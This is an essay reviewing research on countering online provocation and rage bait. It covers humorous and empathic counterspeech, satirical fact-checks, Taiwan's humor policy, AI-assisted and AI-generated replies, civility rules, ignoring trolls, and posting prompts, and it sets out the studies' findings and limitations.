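There is little evidence that answering provocation with a joke works, though people often recommend it. In the most direct test, humorous replies had no detectable effect on people who had posted xenophobic tweets. Satirical fact-checks correct false beliefs about as well as serious fact-checks do, but in one experiment they also increased affective polarization. Provocateurs also use humor, and AI-made comedy about the 2026 Iran war drew millions of views.

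### How a joke could help or backfire

A provocateur who wants furious replies gains less when people laugh. Someone could answer the fake classroom clip by asking where the teacher bought her invisible chair, and a screenshot of that reply would make poor propaganda. People also like sharing funny things, so a joke may reach some who would ignore a correction. It may also make them less defensive, which is partly why the prebunking videos included jokes. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (Boukes and Hameleers, 2022) discusses the theory that working out what a satirist means takes mental effort, which leaves people less able to argue back.

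A joke about a provocation usually has to repeat it, and may introduce it to people who had missed it. A witty reply can also push the original post up the feed, just as an angry one can. Posting the joke separately avoids boosting the original post, but the joke usually still has to repeat the provocation.

The joke about the chair mocks whoever made the clip, whereas a joke about the people who fell for it would humiliate those it needs to win over. In *Is humour effective in combating hate speech?*, Choquette, Bédard and Ben Ismail (2024) cite a warning that humor can push people who are already radicalized further toward violent groups, because it confirms their belief that others humiliate them. They also suggest that humor can discredit extremists among potential sympathizers, so a joke could work on onlookers while backfiring on its target.

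### Joking with people who post hate

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, ran a field experiment on Twitter between November 2020 and January 2021. They looked for English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities, and randomly assigned the senders to one of three kinds of reply or to no reply. The analysis covered 1,350 people. Within a day of the tweet, an account run by the researchers posted one public reply:

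- **Empathy:** a reminder that such language hurts people, for example African Americans.
- **Warning of consequences:** a reminder that the sender's friends and family could see the tweet too.
- **Humor:** a picture of an animal getting in the way, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting."

The empathic reply had small effects. People assigned to receive it were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the original tweet, a difference of 0.21 SD. Over the next four weeks they also sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average, or 0.10 SD, which the University of Zurich reports as a 33% reduction. But they sent about 92 fewer tweets in total, and the xenophobic share did not change detectably, so the reply may have made them tweet less without making them more tolerant.

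The evidence for empathy is also somewhat fragile. After Hangartner and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, none of these effects was statistically significant, but the effect on deletion came very close, and a joint test of four outcomes indicated that the empathic reply had some effect.

The estimated effects of humor were generally smaller, and none of the six was significant. The joint test was not significant either (p = 0.285, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a quarter of the time). Warnings were no more effective than humor.

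This result doesn't prove that humor is useless. With 284 people in the humor group and 538 in the control group, the margin of error was roughly ±0.14 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 SD, the size of the estimated drop in xenophobic tweets after an empathic reply. The animal pictures were also a narrow test of humor. Their message was to stop tweeting, with no joke about what the tweet had said, so they may have come across as a reprimand from a stranger.

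#### What onlookers do

Hangartner and colleagues measured only the senders' behavior, but a joke may matter more to onlookers. A follow-up experiment shows that replies can affect onlookers. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) used 2,102 xenophobic tweets to test replies that asked the sender to consider how such attacks feel. The share of senders who deleted their tweet rose from 5.1% to 8.7%, and the average number of likes per tweet fell from 1.98 to 0.91. The follow-up did not test humor, so nobody knows whether a joke would also have reduced likes.

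An observational study gives humor more support. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, a period of bitter argument about refugees. Software sorted the tweets by style of argument. Its "sarcasm" category also included irony and cynicism, such as a remark that a politician who couldn't compromise should work for the fashion designer Karl Lagerfeld.

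Within discussions, sarcastic tweets tended to precede tweets that were less hateful, toxic and extreme, especially when organized extreme groups were involved. This association usually did not last beyond the next tweet. Simple opinions without insults had the best results overall. Constructive comments, such as those that provided facts, preceded less toxic language but more speech that resembled that of the organized groups.

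These findings suggest that sarcasm can improve the tone of a discussion even if it doesn't reform the person who started it. But people chose when to be sarcastic, and they may have done so more often in discussions that were about to calm down anyway. Lasser and colleagues adjusted for earlier hostility and many other factors but could not rule this out. They also measured participants' language, not how they felt about each other.

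Findings on humor in counterspeech are mixed, according to the literature review in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026). Choquette and colleagues compared two short videos, one funny and one serious, and found that the funny one may have worked less well. The videos were meant to discourage hate speech in general, not to answer a particular post.

### Correcting falsehoods with satire

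Humor has done better at correcting beliefs. In October 2020, Boukes and Hameleers showed Americans a news article that falsely claimed crime was rising around Miami. One version blamed undocumented Latino immigrants. Participants then read a regular fact-check, a satirical one or an unrelated story about a hurricane. The satirical fact-check contained much the same facts as the regular one, but carried the name of the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and included two funny quotes, one of them about a politician testing how much he could get away with.

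| Average score | No correction | Regular fact-check | Satirical fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the false claims (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.79 | 2.95 |
| Perceived accuracy of the false article (1 to 7) | 3.29 | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Affective polarization (−9 to 9) | About 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Both the satirical and the regular fact-check reduced belief in the false claims, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The satirical one may have persuaded a wider range of people, since it lowered agreement with the claims among all kinds of participants, while the regular one did so only among people whose views already fitted the correction. But this difference was not quite statistically significant.

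The satirical fact-check corrected beliefs, but it also polarized readers' feelings about the parties. They scored 0.92 points (0.23 SD) higher on affective polarization than people who saw no correction. Boukes and Hameleers had expected satire to reduce it. The fact-check named no party, but a correction can still give readers evidence that the other side spreads fake news. A campaign that measured only corrected beliefs would have missed this effect.

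The size of the effect is hard to believe. It would be about 10 points on a thermometer from 0 to 100, while a week with far fewer hostile posts on X changed ratings of the other party by only about 2. The margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 18 points, so the true effect may be much smaller. Humor also may not be the cause. The satirical fact-check did not polarize people significantly more than the regular one did, and some participants may have reacted to *The Onion*'s name, since the regular fact-check came from an invented outlet.

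Boukes and Hameleers also summarize two earlier experiments. Vraga, Kim and Cook found that humorous corrections worked better on people convinced by the false information, while people inclined to dismiss the topic found logical corrections more credible. Young and colleagues found that videos corrected false beliefs better than written fact-checks, but funny videos did no better than serious ones.

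Like other survey experiments, the one with *The Onion* couldn't test whether humor attracts attention. In an ordinary feed, a satirical fact-check could do more good than a serious one if more people stopped to read it, even if it corrected beliefs no better.

### Taiwan's "humor over rumor"

Taiwan's government has made humor an official policy against rumors. Audrey Tang (2019), then the country's digital minister, said each ministry had a team to answer a disinformation campaign within 60 minutes, before it reached the masses. The answer could be a short film, a picture or a social media post. Tang has compared these five-person teams to a stand-up comedian's writers. Tang also describes a "triple-two principle," which requires the ministries to publish two pictures within two hours, each with fewer than 200 characters of text.

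Speed matters because people may already have seen the rumor. According to an interview with the development magazine D+C, a reply within the 60-minute limit can work like prebunking, while a late one has little effect on public opinion. The teams also avoid attacking the rumor or the people who spread it. Tang says that such attacks, known in Taiwan as "slapping the face", only reinforce what those people believe. Avoiding attacks also reduces the risk of humiliating the audience, and publishing separate pictures avoids adding replies to the original post.

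Tang's main argument for humor is that nobody can feel joy and outrage about the same thing at the same time, and that people who see both the rumor and the joke on the same day will mostly associate the topic with joy after a night's sleep. The first claim is doubtful if it covers every kind of joke, because people can laugh at someone out of contempt, which is one of the emotions that Brady and colleagues count as outrage. A gentle joke about a rumor may still make people less angry.

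Unlike the speed targets, the results are not well documented. Quartz's *Taiwan is using humor to quash coronavirus fake news* reports Tang's account that the tactic effectively quashed misinformation about COVID-19. Taiwan was also unusually successful at containing the virus, which could have made the government's messages more credible whether or not they were funny. No published study seems to compare answering rumors with jokes to answering them plainly. The ministries could test this by choosing at random which rumors get a joke, then tracking how far each rumor spreads and how many people still believe it a week later.

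### NAFO's memes

NAFO, the North Atlantic Fellas Organization, is a pro-Ukrainian online movement that uses memes against Russian propaganda. It relies on volunteers and has no ministry behind it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), an interview study of hacktivists (people who use hacking and related tactics for political causes), reports that some of them took part in NAFO and tried to drown out false claims with a mass of their own posts. One said the goal was to "curtail misinformers' ability to gain followers".

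They combined this with doxing (publishing someone's personal information without consent). So even if Russian propagandists had lost followers, it would be hard to tell whether ridicule or intimidation was the cause. Doxing also gives the other side a real grievance to publicize.

Participants explained in the interviews what they wanted to achieve, but the interviews did not measure how quickly the memes appeared, how many people saw them or whether anyone changed their mind. A movement like this may also affect its own members most, by giving them company and a reason to keep posting. That could help a cause survive a long war without making Russian propaganda less effective.

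### Provocateurs joke too

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, AI-generated videos of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures spread widely on social media. *When Virality Is The Message* (DiResta, 2026) describes videos set to catchy rap songs in which toy soldiers come home in tiny coffins. Others used little shoes and a plastic backpack beside rubble to evoke the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The videos combined humor and outrage by mocking Trump while also expressing grief and moral accusation.

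Most of the popular videos carried the logo of a group called Explosive News, also known as Explosive Media. The group told *The New Yorker* that it was run by students and completely independent. But Newswav's *Iran’s AI memes are reaching people who don’t follow the news* reports that the group's spokesperson admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a client, and that the videos contained disinformation and antisemitic tropes. Comedy can also make hostility toward a group look harmless. Schmid (2023), in *Humorous hate speech on social media*, warns that jokes that denigrate social groups can do as much harm as hate speech.

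State-made Lego satire is older than this technology. China's state news agency released a video in 2020 that mocked America's response to the coronavirus, and it got millions of views. According to 404 Media's *Iran is winning the AI slop propaganda war* (2026), the speed and scale of production were new in 2026.

DiResta argues that ridicule is very hard to counter because a factual reply looks plodding and humorless beside it. People also share such videos without agreeing with them, sometimes just because they're amazed that a government would make them. The experiment with *The Onion* is somewhat encouraging because the dry fact-check corrected beliefs as effectively as the funny one. But participants had to read the fact-check, and much of what the Lego videos express is scorn or grief, which a fact-check can't correct.

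Governments may struggle to respond with internet humor because, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out, official messages usually pass through several layers of legal and political review. Taiwan's use of small teams is one way around this. The White House also published joking war videos, including one that mixed footage of airstrikes with cartoon bowling in the style of a Nintendo game. Its press secretary boasted of more than 2 billion impressions, but an impression only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. DiResta thinks these videos were meant for people who already supported the war, so they were not meant to calm anyone down.

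Nobody has shown how the Iranian Lego videos affected their viewers. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, reports millions of views but says their influence is unclear. In an experiment, Boukes and LaMarre (2023) found that one-sided satire about the United States made younger Americans less patriotic and older ones more so. If the Lego videos had a similar effect, they might divide Americans further while barely changing average opinion, which would suit a provocateur.

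## Do civility norms and de-escalation work?

Posting a community's rules can improve newcomers' behavior when moderators enforce the rules. Reminders to be civil have done little on their own, and the effects of methods that make people feel warmer toward opponents wear off within about two weeks. The advice to ignore provocateurs makes sense for one person deciding whether to reply. But nobody seems to have tested it on a whole community, and fake accounts can post replies even when real people don't.

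### Stating the rules

The best evidence for posting rules comes from r/science, a discussion group on Reddit that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. In a typical month, its roughly 1,200 volunteer moderators removed about half of all comments by newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on 2,190 discussions over 29 days. A notice with the rules appeared at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators changed the group's code so that they couldn't see which discussions had the notice, so it couldn't influence what they removed.

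The notice made newcomers' comments about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, from a starting level that Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives as 52.5%. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average, which is evidence against the worry that strict rules scare people away but meant more work for moderators. If newcomers would have written 100 comments without the notice, moderators would have removed 47 or 48 of them. With the notice, newcomers write 170 comments and moderators remove about 67, so the number of rule-breaking comments rises even though their share falls.

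Following the rules of r/science involves more than being civil. According to Pacific Standard, the notice banned jokes, memes, off-topic remarks and medical advice as well as abuse, and Matias counted all removed comments together. Some of the improvement may have come from people who hadn't known jokes were forbidden. Matias also couldn't tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted better-behaved people.

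A general reminder to be civil had no detectable effect in another Reddit experiment. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) assigned 520 Americans to six private groups, where they discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. In two of the groups, a message asked members to "stay civil, respectful, and on topic." Comments in those groups were no less toxic than in the two control groups, and the change in members' affective polarization was no different.

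This is weak evidence against reminders. With only two groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and average toxicity was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little room for improvement. Oswald and colleagues also note that they stated a norm without enforcing it, and that removing or penalizing toxic comments might have worked. r/science did remove newcomers' comments that broke the rules. People may also have learned something new from the r/science notice, whereas someone who insults a stranger in a political argument usually knows that it's rude.

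*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven short messages on 4,081 Americans before they entered a simulated Facebook feed. One message asked people to consider what others would do, and another asked them to let negative emotions cool down. None of the messages made people react less to harmful posts. Several made people react more to harmless ones, and the message about what others would do had the strongest effect. People who saw that message reacted about 2.8 times for every ten of the most harmless posts, compared with 1.7 times in the control group. Both groups reacted about 1.1 times for every ten of the most harmful posts.

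That could still help on a platform that ranks posts by engagement. In the control group, the most harmful posts got about 70% as many reactions as the most harmless ones, compared with about 41% in the group that saw the message about others' behavior. The most harmful posts would therefore probably rank lower in the feed. But the message didn't tell people what others actually do, so someone who believes that most users are hostile could take it as permission to be hostile too.

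### Correcting false impressions of other people

Many people overestimate how angry others are online. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, then asked observers to judge the same posts. Observers tended to infer more outrage than the writers reported. The gap was larger among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

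The researchers then ran experiments with feeds made up of posts that observers tend to see as more outraged than the posts really are. People who saw these feeds thought the whole network was more outraged, and that its members accepted hostile language more, disliked opponents more and held more extreme views. Carriere (2026) checked the results independently in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found that an error had duplicated some of the data in three of the five studies, but got the same effects after correcting it.

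Whether the gap comes from writers or observers is less clear. Some writers may express more outrage than they feel, in which case observers are reading the posts correctly. In an interview republished by Nordot, Brady said that early data suggested such exaggeration couldn't fully explain the result, but that the study wasn't designed to settle the question. Writers may also play down their anger when a researcher asks about it.

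People also overestimate how many users post harmful things. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), 1,090 Americans guessed what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment within 18 months. The average guess was about 41%, and the true figure was 3%. Participants were much closer when they guessed how much of everything on Reddit those toxic accounts wrote, answering 38% when the true figure was 33%. They seem to have noticed roughly how much these accounts post but imagined far more people behind it. Provocateurs who run hundreds of fake accounts would make this mistake even easier.

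People overestimate the number of hostile users, but the size of the error depends on what counts as toxic. The average guess is 13 times too high under the strictest definition, which counts the 3% of accounts that had posted a comment a program predicted nine out of ten people would find severely toxic. If five out of ten is enough, 33% of accounts had posted at least one such comment, and the average guess is 8 points too high.

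Lee and colleagues tested a correction by telling some of 611 participants the true figures and giving the others a short history of Reddit. People who learned the figures felt better, saw less moral decline in the United States, and understood better that other Americans don't want harmful content either. They were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting. The experiment didn't measure what participants posted afterward or how they felt about political opponents. The better mood may also have little to do with social media, since almost any good news would cheer people more than a short history of Reddit.

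Brady recommends that ordinary users pause at an inflammatory post and remember that it may not show how the average person feels (Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think*, 2023). The advice is a reasonable inference from the findings, but neither project tested whether people who follow it become less hostile.

### Changing how people answer

An AI assistant can make a political argument feel more respectful if the person using it wants the help. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans and paired them online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. At every other turn, it intercepted that person's message and offered three new versions:

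- **Restatement** repeated the partner's main point to show that the writer had understood it.
- **Validation** accepted that the partner could reasonably hold a different view, without agreeing with it.
- **Politeness** made the same statement in more courteous words.

The writer could send one of these versions, edit it, or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

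The partners of people who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 points better than the control group did, mainly for how understood and respected they felt. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the same right to argue their views that one wants for oneself. The gain was about 6 points in conversations long enough for four suggestions. The people who used the assistant didn't think the conversation was better, but they gained about as much in reciprocity as their partners. Views on gun laws changed no more than in ordinary conversations.

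The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. The setting was also much gentler than a public feed, because two people talked privately, with no audience and no ranking system to promote the sharpest remarks. An assistant of this kind could help someone who is about to lose their temper, but a provocateur would turn it off.

AI has done worse in unsolicited messages to strangers. In June and July 2024, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, randomly assigned 2,664 X users who had posted something hateful to receive one of four types of reply or none. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned that hateful posts could damage the user's reputation, and was either a standard message or one that the language model Llama 3 had tailored to the post. The replies came from accounts that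 looked like ordinary users' accounts. The researchers then tracked each person for two weeks.

| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts over the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

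The standard warning worked best, reducing hateful posts by about one per person. People posted more hate after the tailored warning than after the standard one, and tailored empathy led to more toxic language than standard empathy. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized the tailored replies as AI-written and felt deceived.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers made 18 comparisons, so about one would have been statistically significant by chance even if none of the replies had any effect. Four were significant, but none strongly enough to pass a standard correction for that many tests. This caveat applies equally to the favorable results for the standard warning and the unfavorable results for AI. The safest conclusion is that tailoring showed no benefit.

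The results for empathy are more surprising because they reverse an earlier finding. When Hangartner and colleagues sent empathic replies on Twitter in 2020 and 2021, more people deleted their tweets. When Bär and colleagues sent such replies in 2024, fewer people did, although only the effect of the tailored reply was statistically significant. Advice based on one platform in one year may therefore not hold later. Bär and colleagues, who modeled their standard messages on the earlier work, suggest that X may have become more hostile since then.

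The experiment also shows why ratings of a reply can mislead. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that tailored AI replies can seem more persuasive than standard ones, but it measured how good people thought the replies were. A bystander may admire a thoughtful reply that only annoys the person it scolds. AI may be more useful for helping people reply than for replying itself. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech* recommends it as support for people who want to answer hate speech but feel unsure how, which is closer to how the gun-law assistant worked.

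### Reducing hostility directly

A single message or video can make people noticeably warmer toward the other party for a short time. The largest test is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, for which researchers and campaigners submitted 252 ideas. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans (*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, 2024).

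Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, by an average of 5.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is about 0.24 SD, more than twice the shift that Piccardi and colleagues got by reordering feeds. The best treatment, a video in which pairs of British people get along despite their political differences, reduced animosity by 10.5 points. On an ordinary feed, though, the video would have to compete for attention with other posts, including rage bait.

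Feeling warmer toward opponents and rejecting political violence were fairly separate. Only five treatments reduced support for partisan violence, by 2.8 points at most, and six reduced support for undemocratic practices. Support for violence was already low, at about 11 out of 100, so it had less room to fall. The treatments that most reduced support for violence and undemocratic practices included telling people what the other side actually believes, such as how few of its supporters would accept undemocratic actions. This supports correcting false impressions more strongly than the Reddit study does, although the impressions concerned opponents' opinions and not how many people post abuse. Animosity still matters for democracy, because treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates.

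*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average gain in warmth was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, almost the same as in the Challenge, and it was gone within two weeks. This is consistent with the stated aim of Voelkel and colleagues, who wanted to know which ideas work at all, so that schools, campaigners or platforms could build on them, and weren't looking for lasting change from one exposure. But someone who watches one reconciliation video and then returns to the same angry feed will probably be about as hostile as before within a month.

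Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood also ran two large experiments of their own on combining and repeating treatments. Olson (2025), in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, reports that they consider real dialogue the most effective method but hard to provide on a large scale. They also want changes in how political leaders behave and in the incentives that reward conflict. Chatbots could provide conversations cheaply, and they reduced polarization in one experiment. But *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* notes that getting partisans to take part is still a practical problem. The people who most enjoy attacking opponents are presumably the least likely to sign up.

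### Is it better to ignore provocateurs?

The case for ignoring provocateurs is that an angry reply rewards them if they want a reaction, and also helps the post spread. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes trolling as posting inflammatory messages to provoke and upset people, and notes that trolls can use it strategically to make constructive conversation impossible.

Research on feedback gives the advice some indirect support. Brady and colleagues found in 2021 that people whose outrage earned likes and shares later expressed slightly more of it. In the private Reddit groups, people whose comments had gained upvotes tended to write more afterward. But likes and upvotes mostly show approval, so neither result shows that a provocateur who gets no angry replies will stop.

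The experiments on counterspeech come closer to testing silence, because their control groups got no reply from the researchers. On X in 2024, silence led people to delete more hateful posts than empathy did, but slightly fewer than a standard warning did. On Twitter a few years earlier, silence did worse than empathy. Other users could still reply to everyone, so these comparisons only test the effect of one stranger's reply. They suggest that such a reply has little effect on the person who posted.

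A reply may affect other users more than the person it answers. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, 2023) reports an experiment with 753 AI-written replies to tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, those with a reply got over 20% less engagement from other users. The replies that Gennaro and colleagues tested also reduced likes. So a calm reply can reduce a post's reach, even though a furious one may increase it. Both experiments dealt with hate speech, and many of the tweets had a small audience, so one more reply might not affect a professional rage-bait account that gets thousands of comments.

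Silence can also do harm if it spreads from the provocateur's posts to the whole discussion. In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, people who found a group toxic and disrespectful were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, those with the same impression tended to write more. Reasonable people may therefore leave the discussion to the few who enjoy a fight, and onlookers would then get the false impression that Lee and colleagues found. People can ignore a provocateur and still take part in the discussion, for example by skipping rage bait about a mosque but posting a photograph from its open day.

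#### When machines supply the replies

Ignoring a post deprives it of attention only if everyone else ignores it too. One person's silence makes almost no difference to a post with a thousand replies, so advice to ignore it works only if many strangers hold back together, and each of them has a reason to make an exception. Fake accounts make that advice even less effective.

Suppose a platform gives a post five points for each reply, and a piece of rage bait would normally get 40 angry replies. If half of those people don't reply, the post loses 100 points. The provocateur can replace the missing replies with 20 fake comments, which would cost about 14 euro cents at the price researchers paid in the test for a NATO research center. Some operators, like those behind the Telegram accounts Graphika studied, can supply such comments themselves.

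The example assumes that the platform treats fake replies like real ones. Silence would be more effective if the platform detected fake replies or stopped counting angry replies in a post's favor. Even without those changes, real people who stay quiet deny the provocateur real replies to screenshot. A screenshot of a real Muslim cursing all Britons is strong propaganda, while a fake one can embarrass the provocateur if a journalist checks the account. People who don't reply also spare themselves and their followers an unpleasant exchange, but they can't stop the post from spreading on their own.

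The advice works badly in some situations. A person harassed by hundreds of accounts can't end the harassment by ignoring them, and a false rumor about a crime may need a quick answer no matter who started it. In such cases, people can answer in a separate post, as Taiwan's ministries do.

### Does civility silence justified anger?

Calls for civility can protect people who have done wrong from the people they have harmed. Suppose a hospital ignores warnings about a surgeon and a patient dies. The patient's daughter is entitled to be furious, and a calm post would understate what happened. The managers can easily stay polite because they have lost nothing. If the rule is "no anger," moderators will remove the daughter's post and leave the hospital's statement up. Protest movements face the same problem because they often have to make people angry about an injustice before anyone will act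 on it. Oswald and colleagues cite research that treats some incivility as political dissent.

A rule about tone can even help provocateurs. People baited by a mildly worded post, such as the Japanese one that ended "I wonder why", might well reply with an insult. Moderators who judge only the wording would then punish the person who was baited and leave the original post up.

The best reply to this objection is that norms can govern how people treat each other without banning anger. A community can let the daughter write that the managers let her father die and should lose their jobs, while forbidding her to threaten their children, publish their home addresses or say that immigrants like the surgeon are vermin. Such a norm distinguishes holding someone responsible for an act from attacking people for belonging to a group, and it applies equally to calm and furious posts.

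Argyle and colleagues had a similar distinction in mind. Partly in response to critics who think researchers overvalue civility, they defined a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood. Democratic reciprocity doesn't require anyone to agree or condone harmful ideas. In the version they quote, people owe respect to those who make "a good-faith effort" to justify their views to others. A provocateur who posts rage bait to earn money or divide a country makes no such effort, so this norm doesn't oblige anyone to engage with them.

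Some evidence suggests that rules and rephrasing need not silence people. Newcomers to r/science commented more when they saw the rules, and the suggested messages about gun laws covered the same topics as the originals. But neither finding is conclusive, because Matias didn't report whether the newcomers who commented were angry or had been mistreated, and a rephrased message can keep its topic while making a much weaker accusation. For example, "This law killed my son" and "I understand your concern, but I lost my son" are both about gun laws, but only the first blames the law for the death.

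Enforcement is the harder problem because moderators have to decide whether a post attacks a government or a people, and even the experts in Ferrara's study often disagreed about borderline posts. People with influence can also report their critics for abuse, and a busy moderator may agree. Communities could reduce this risk by publishing their rules with examples of permitted anger, letting people appeal, and checking whether moderators remove complaints about powerful people more often than complaints from them. Researchers who test civility rules could count how much legitimate criticism disappears along with the abuse.

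## Does slowing people down before they post or share work?

Slowing people down reduces how much they post and share, usually by 5% to 25%. Some prompts mainly reduce the content they target, but general obstacles reduce the sharing of ordinary news as much as that of rage bait. In the main experiment that also measured feelings toward opponents, removing reshared posts did not detectably change those feelings.

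Platforms can add friction with prompts, which ask people to think again but let them carry on, or with limits, such as allowing them to forward a message to only one chat at a time. Prompts can influence only the real people who answer a provocation or pass it on, because software that posts automatically won't reconsider and may never see the prompt. Limits also apply to fake accounts, although an operator can get around them by running more accounts.

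### A second look at an angry reply

Prebunking had no detectable effect on how hostile people's own writing was, but a prompt at the moment of posting has had a small effect. In early 2021, Twitter tested a message that appeared when someone was about to send a reply that its software had flagged as offensive. The message showed the reply again and let the person edit it, delete it or send it anyway. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on 219,052 users over six weeks, half of whom never saw the message. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

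People in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. They sent about 200 replies in total, as many as the control group, so the prompt didn't make them withdraw from conversations. The effect is only 0.02 standard deviations because the number of offensive replies varies widely from person to person.

Of every 100 replies that triggered the prompt, people sent 69 unchanged, canceled 9 and revised 22. The researchers examined 100 revised replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. About 8% of all prompted replies therefore became less offensive.

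Twitter's announcements made the prompt sound more effective than it was in the experiment. Nieman Lab (2021) reports the company's claim that 34% of users in earlier tests revised or dropped their reply, and Twitter gave a figure of around 47% for Portuguese speakers in Brazil. The corresponding figure in the experiment was 31%, including revisions that added asterisks.

The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But people canceled a smaller share of replies each time they saw the prompt, down from 11% the first time, so Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing its wording and design from time to time.

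Their software looked for threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals, so it would miss rage bait written in polite language. The prompt is more useful for people the bait has provoked, because each insult it prevents is one the provocateur can't screenshot. The prompt also puts little burden on people with good reason to be angry, since they can still send what they wrote.

### Reading the article first

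In 2020 Twitter also began prompting people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened. According to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020), Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. Some then decided not to retweet, but Twitter didn't say how many.

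*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts and found that people had not clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. This was more common for extreme political content and for content that matched the user's own politics. If 25% of people read before sharing and a prompt raised that by a third, to about 33%, two-thirds would still share without reading.

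Reading an article before sharing it helps only if the article is calmer or more accurate than its headline. The fake classroom clip was 15 seconds long and had no accompanying article, so people who watched to the end had nothing more to read or watch.

### Thinking about accuracy

An accuracy prompt often asks people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they share anything. The best summary of the evidence pools all 20 experiments that one research group ran between 2017 and 2020, which had 26,863 participants in total. The prompts made people about 10% less willing to share false headlines and had no clear effect on their willingness to share true ones.

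With the prompts, average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.34 to 0.31 for false headlines and stayed at about 0.40 for true ones. The gap between the two grew by 72%, but this was a small absolute change because the gap started at about 0.05. The group included every relevant experiment it had run, so it didn't leave out failures. But the experiments measured only what people said they would share, and the prompts worked less well in samples that resembled the general public than among people who do online tasks for pay.

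#### Is accuracy the right thing to ask about?

McLoughlin and colleagues doubted that such prompts would work on outrageous content, because people often share it to condemn someone or show loyalty. The pooled experiments give this objection some support. The prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines people found least believable (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompts' effect on it was 0.77). They would therefore do little to reduce sharing of a plausible fake, and might not reduce sharing of a true story with a spiteful caption at all.

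Other findings count against the objection. The prompts improved people's choices slightly more when headlines suited their politics, so partisans weren't ignoring them. *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026) found that making people feel warmer toward the other party produced no measurable change in their willingness to share true or false news. If dislike of opponents were the main reason for sharing falsehoods, one would expect some change. But someone can be outraged by a particular act without disliking the other party, so this isn't a direct test either. Researchers could run one by giving half of the participants an accuracy prompt before showing everyone the high-outrage and low-outrage headlines that McLoughlin and colleagues have already prepared.

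Accuracy prompts may not work by making people think about accuracy. Guriev and Henry estimated why several measures, including fact-checks and accuracy prompts, change what people share. They found that the measures worked by making people think about their reputation and by making sharing less convenient, while changes in how true people thought a story was played a negligible role. If that is right, a prompt could discourage someone whose friends would be embarrassed by a hateful video but would do little in a group that applauds such videos.

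*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on ordinary Facebook use during the 2022 French presidential election. The experiment tested brief messages of the kind that had made people more accurate and civil in earlier research, but they did little to offset the harms of using Facebook.

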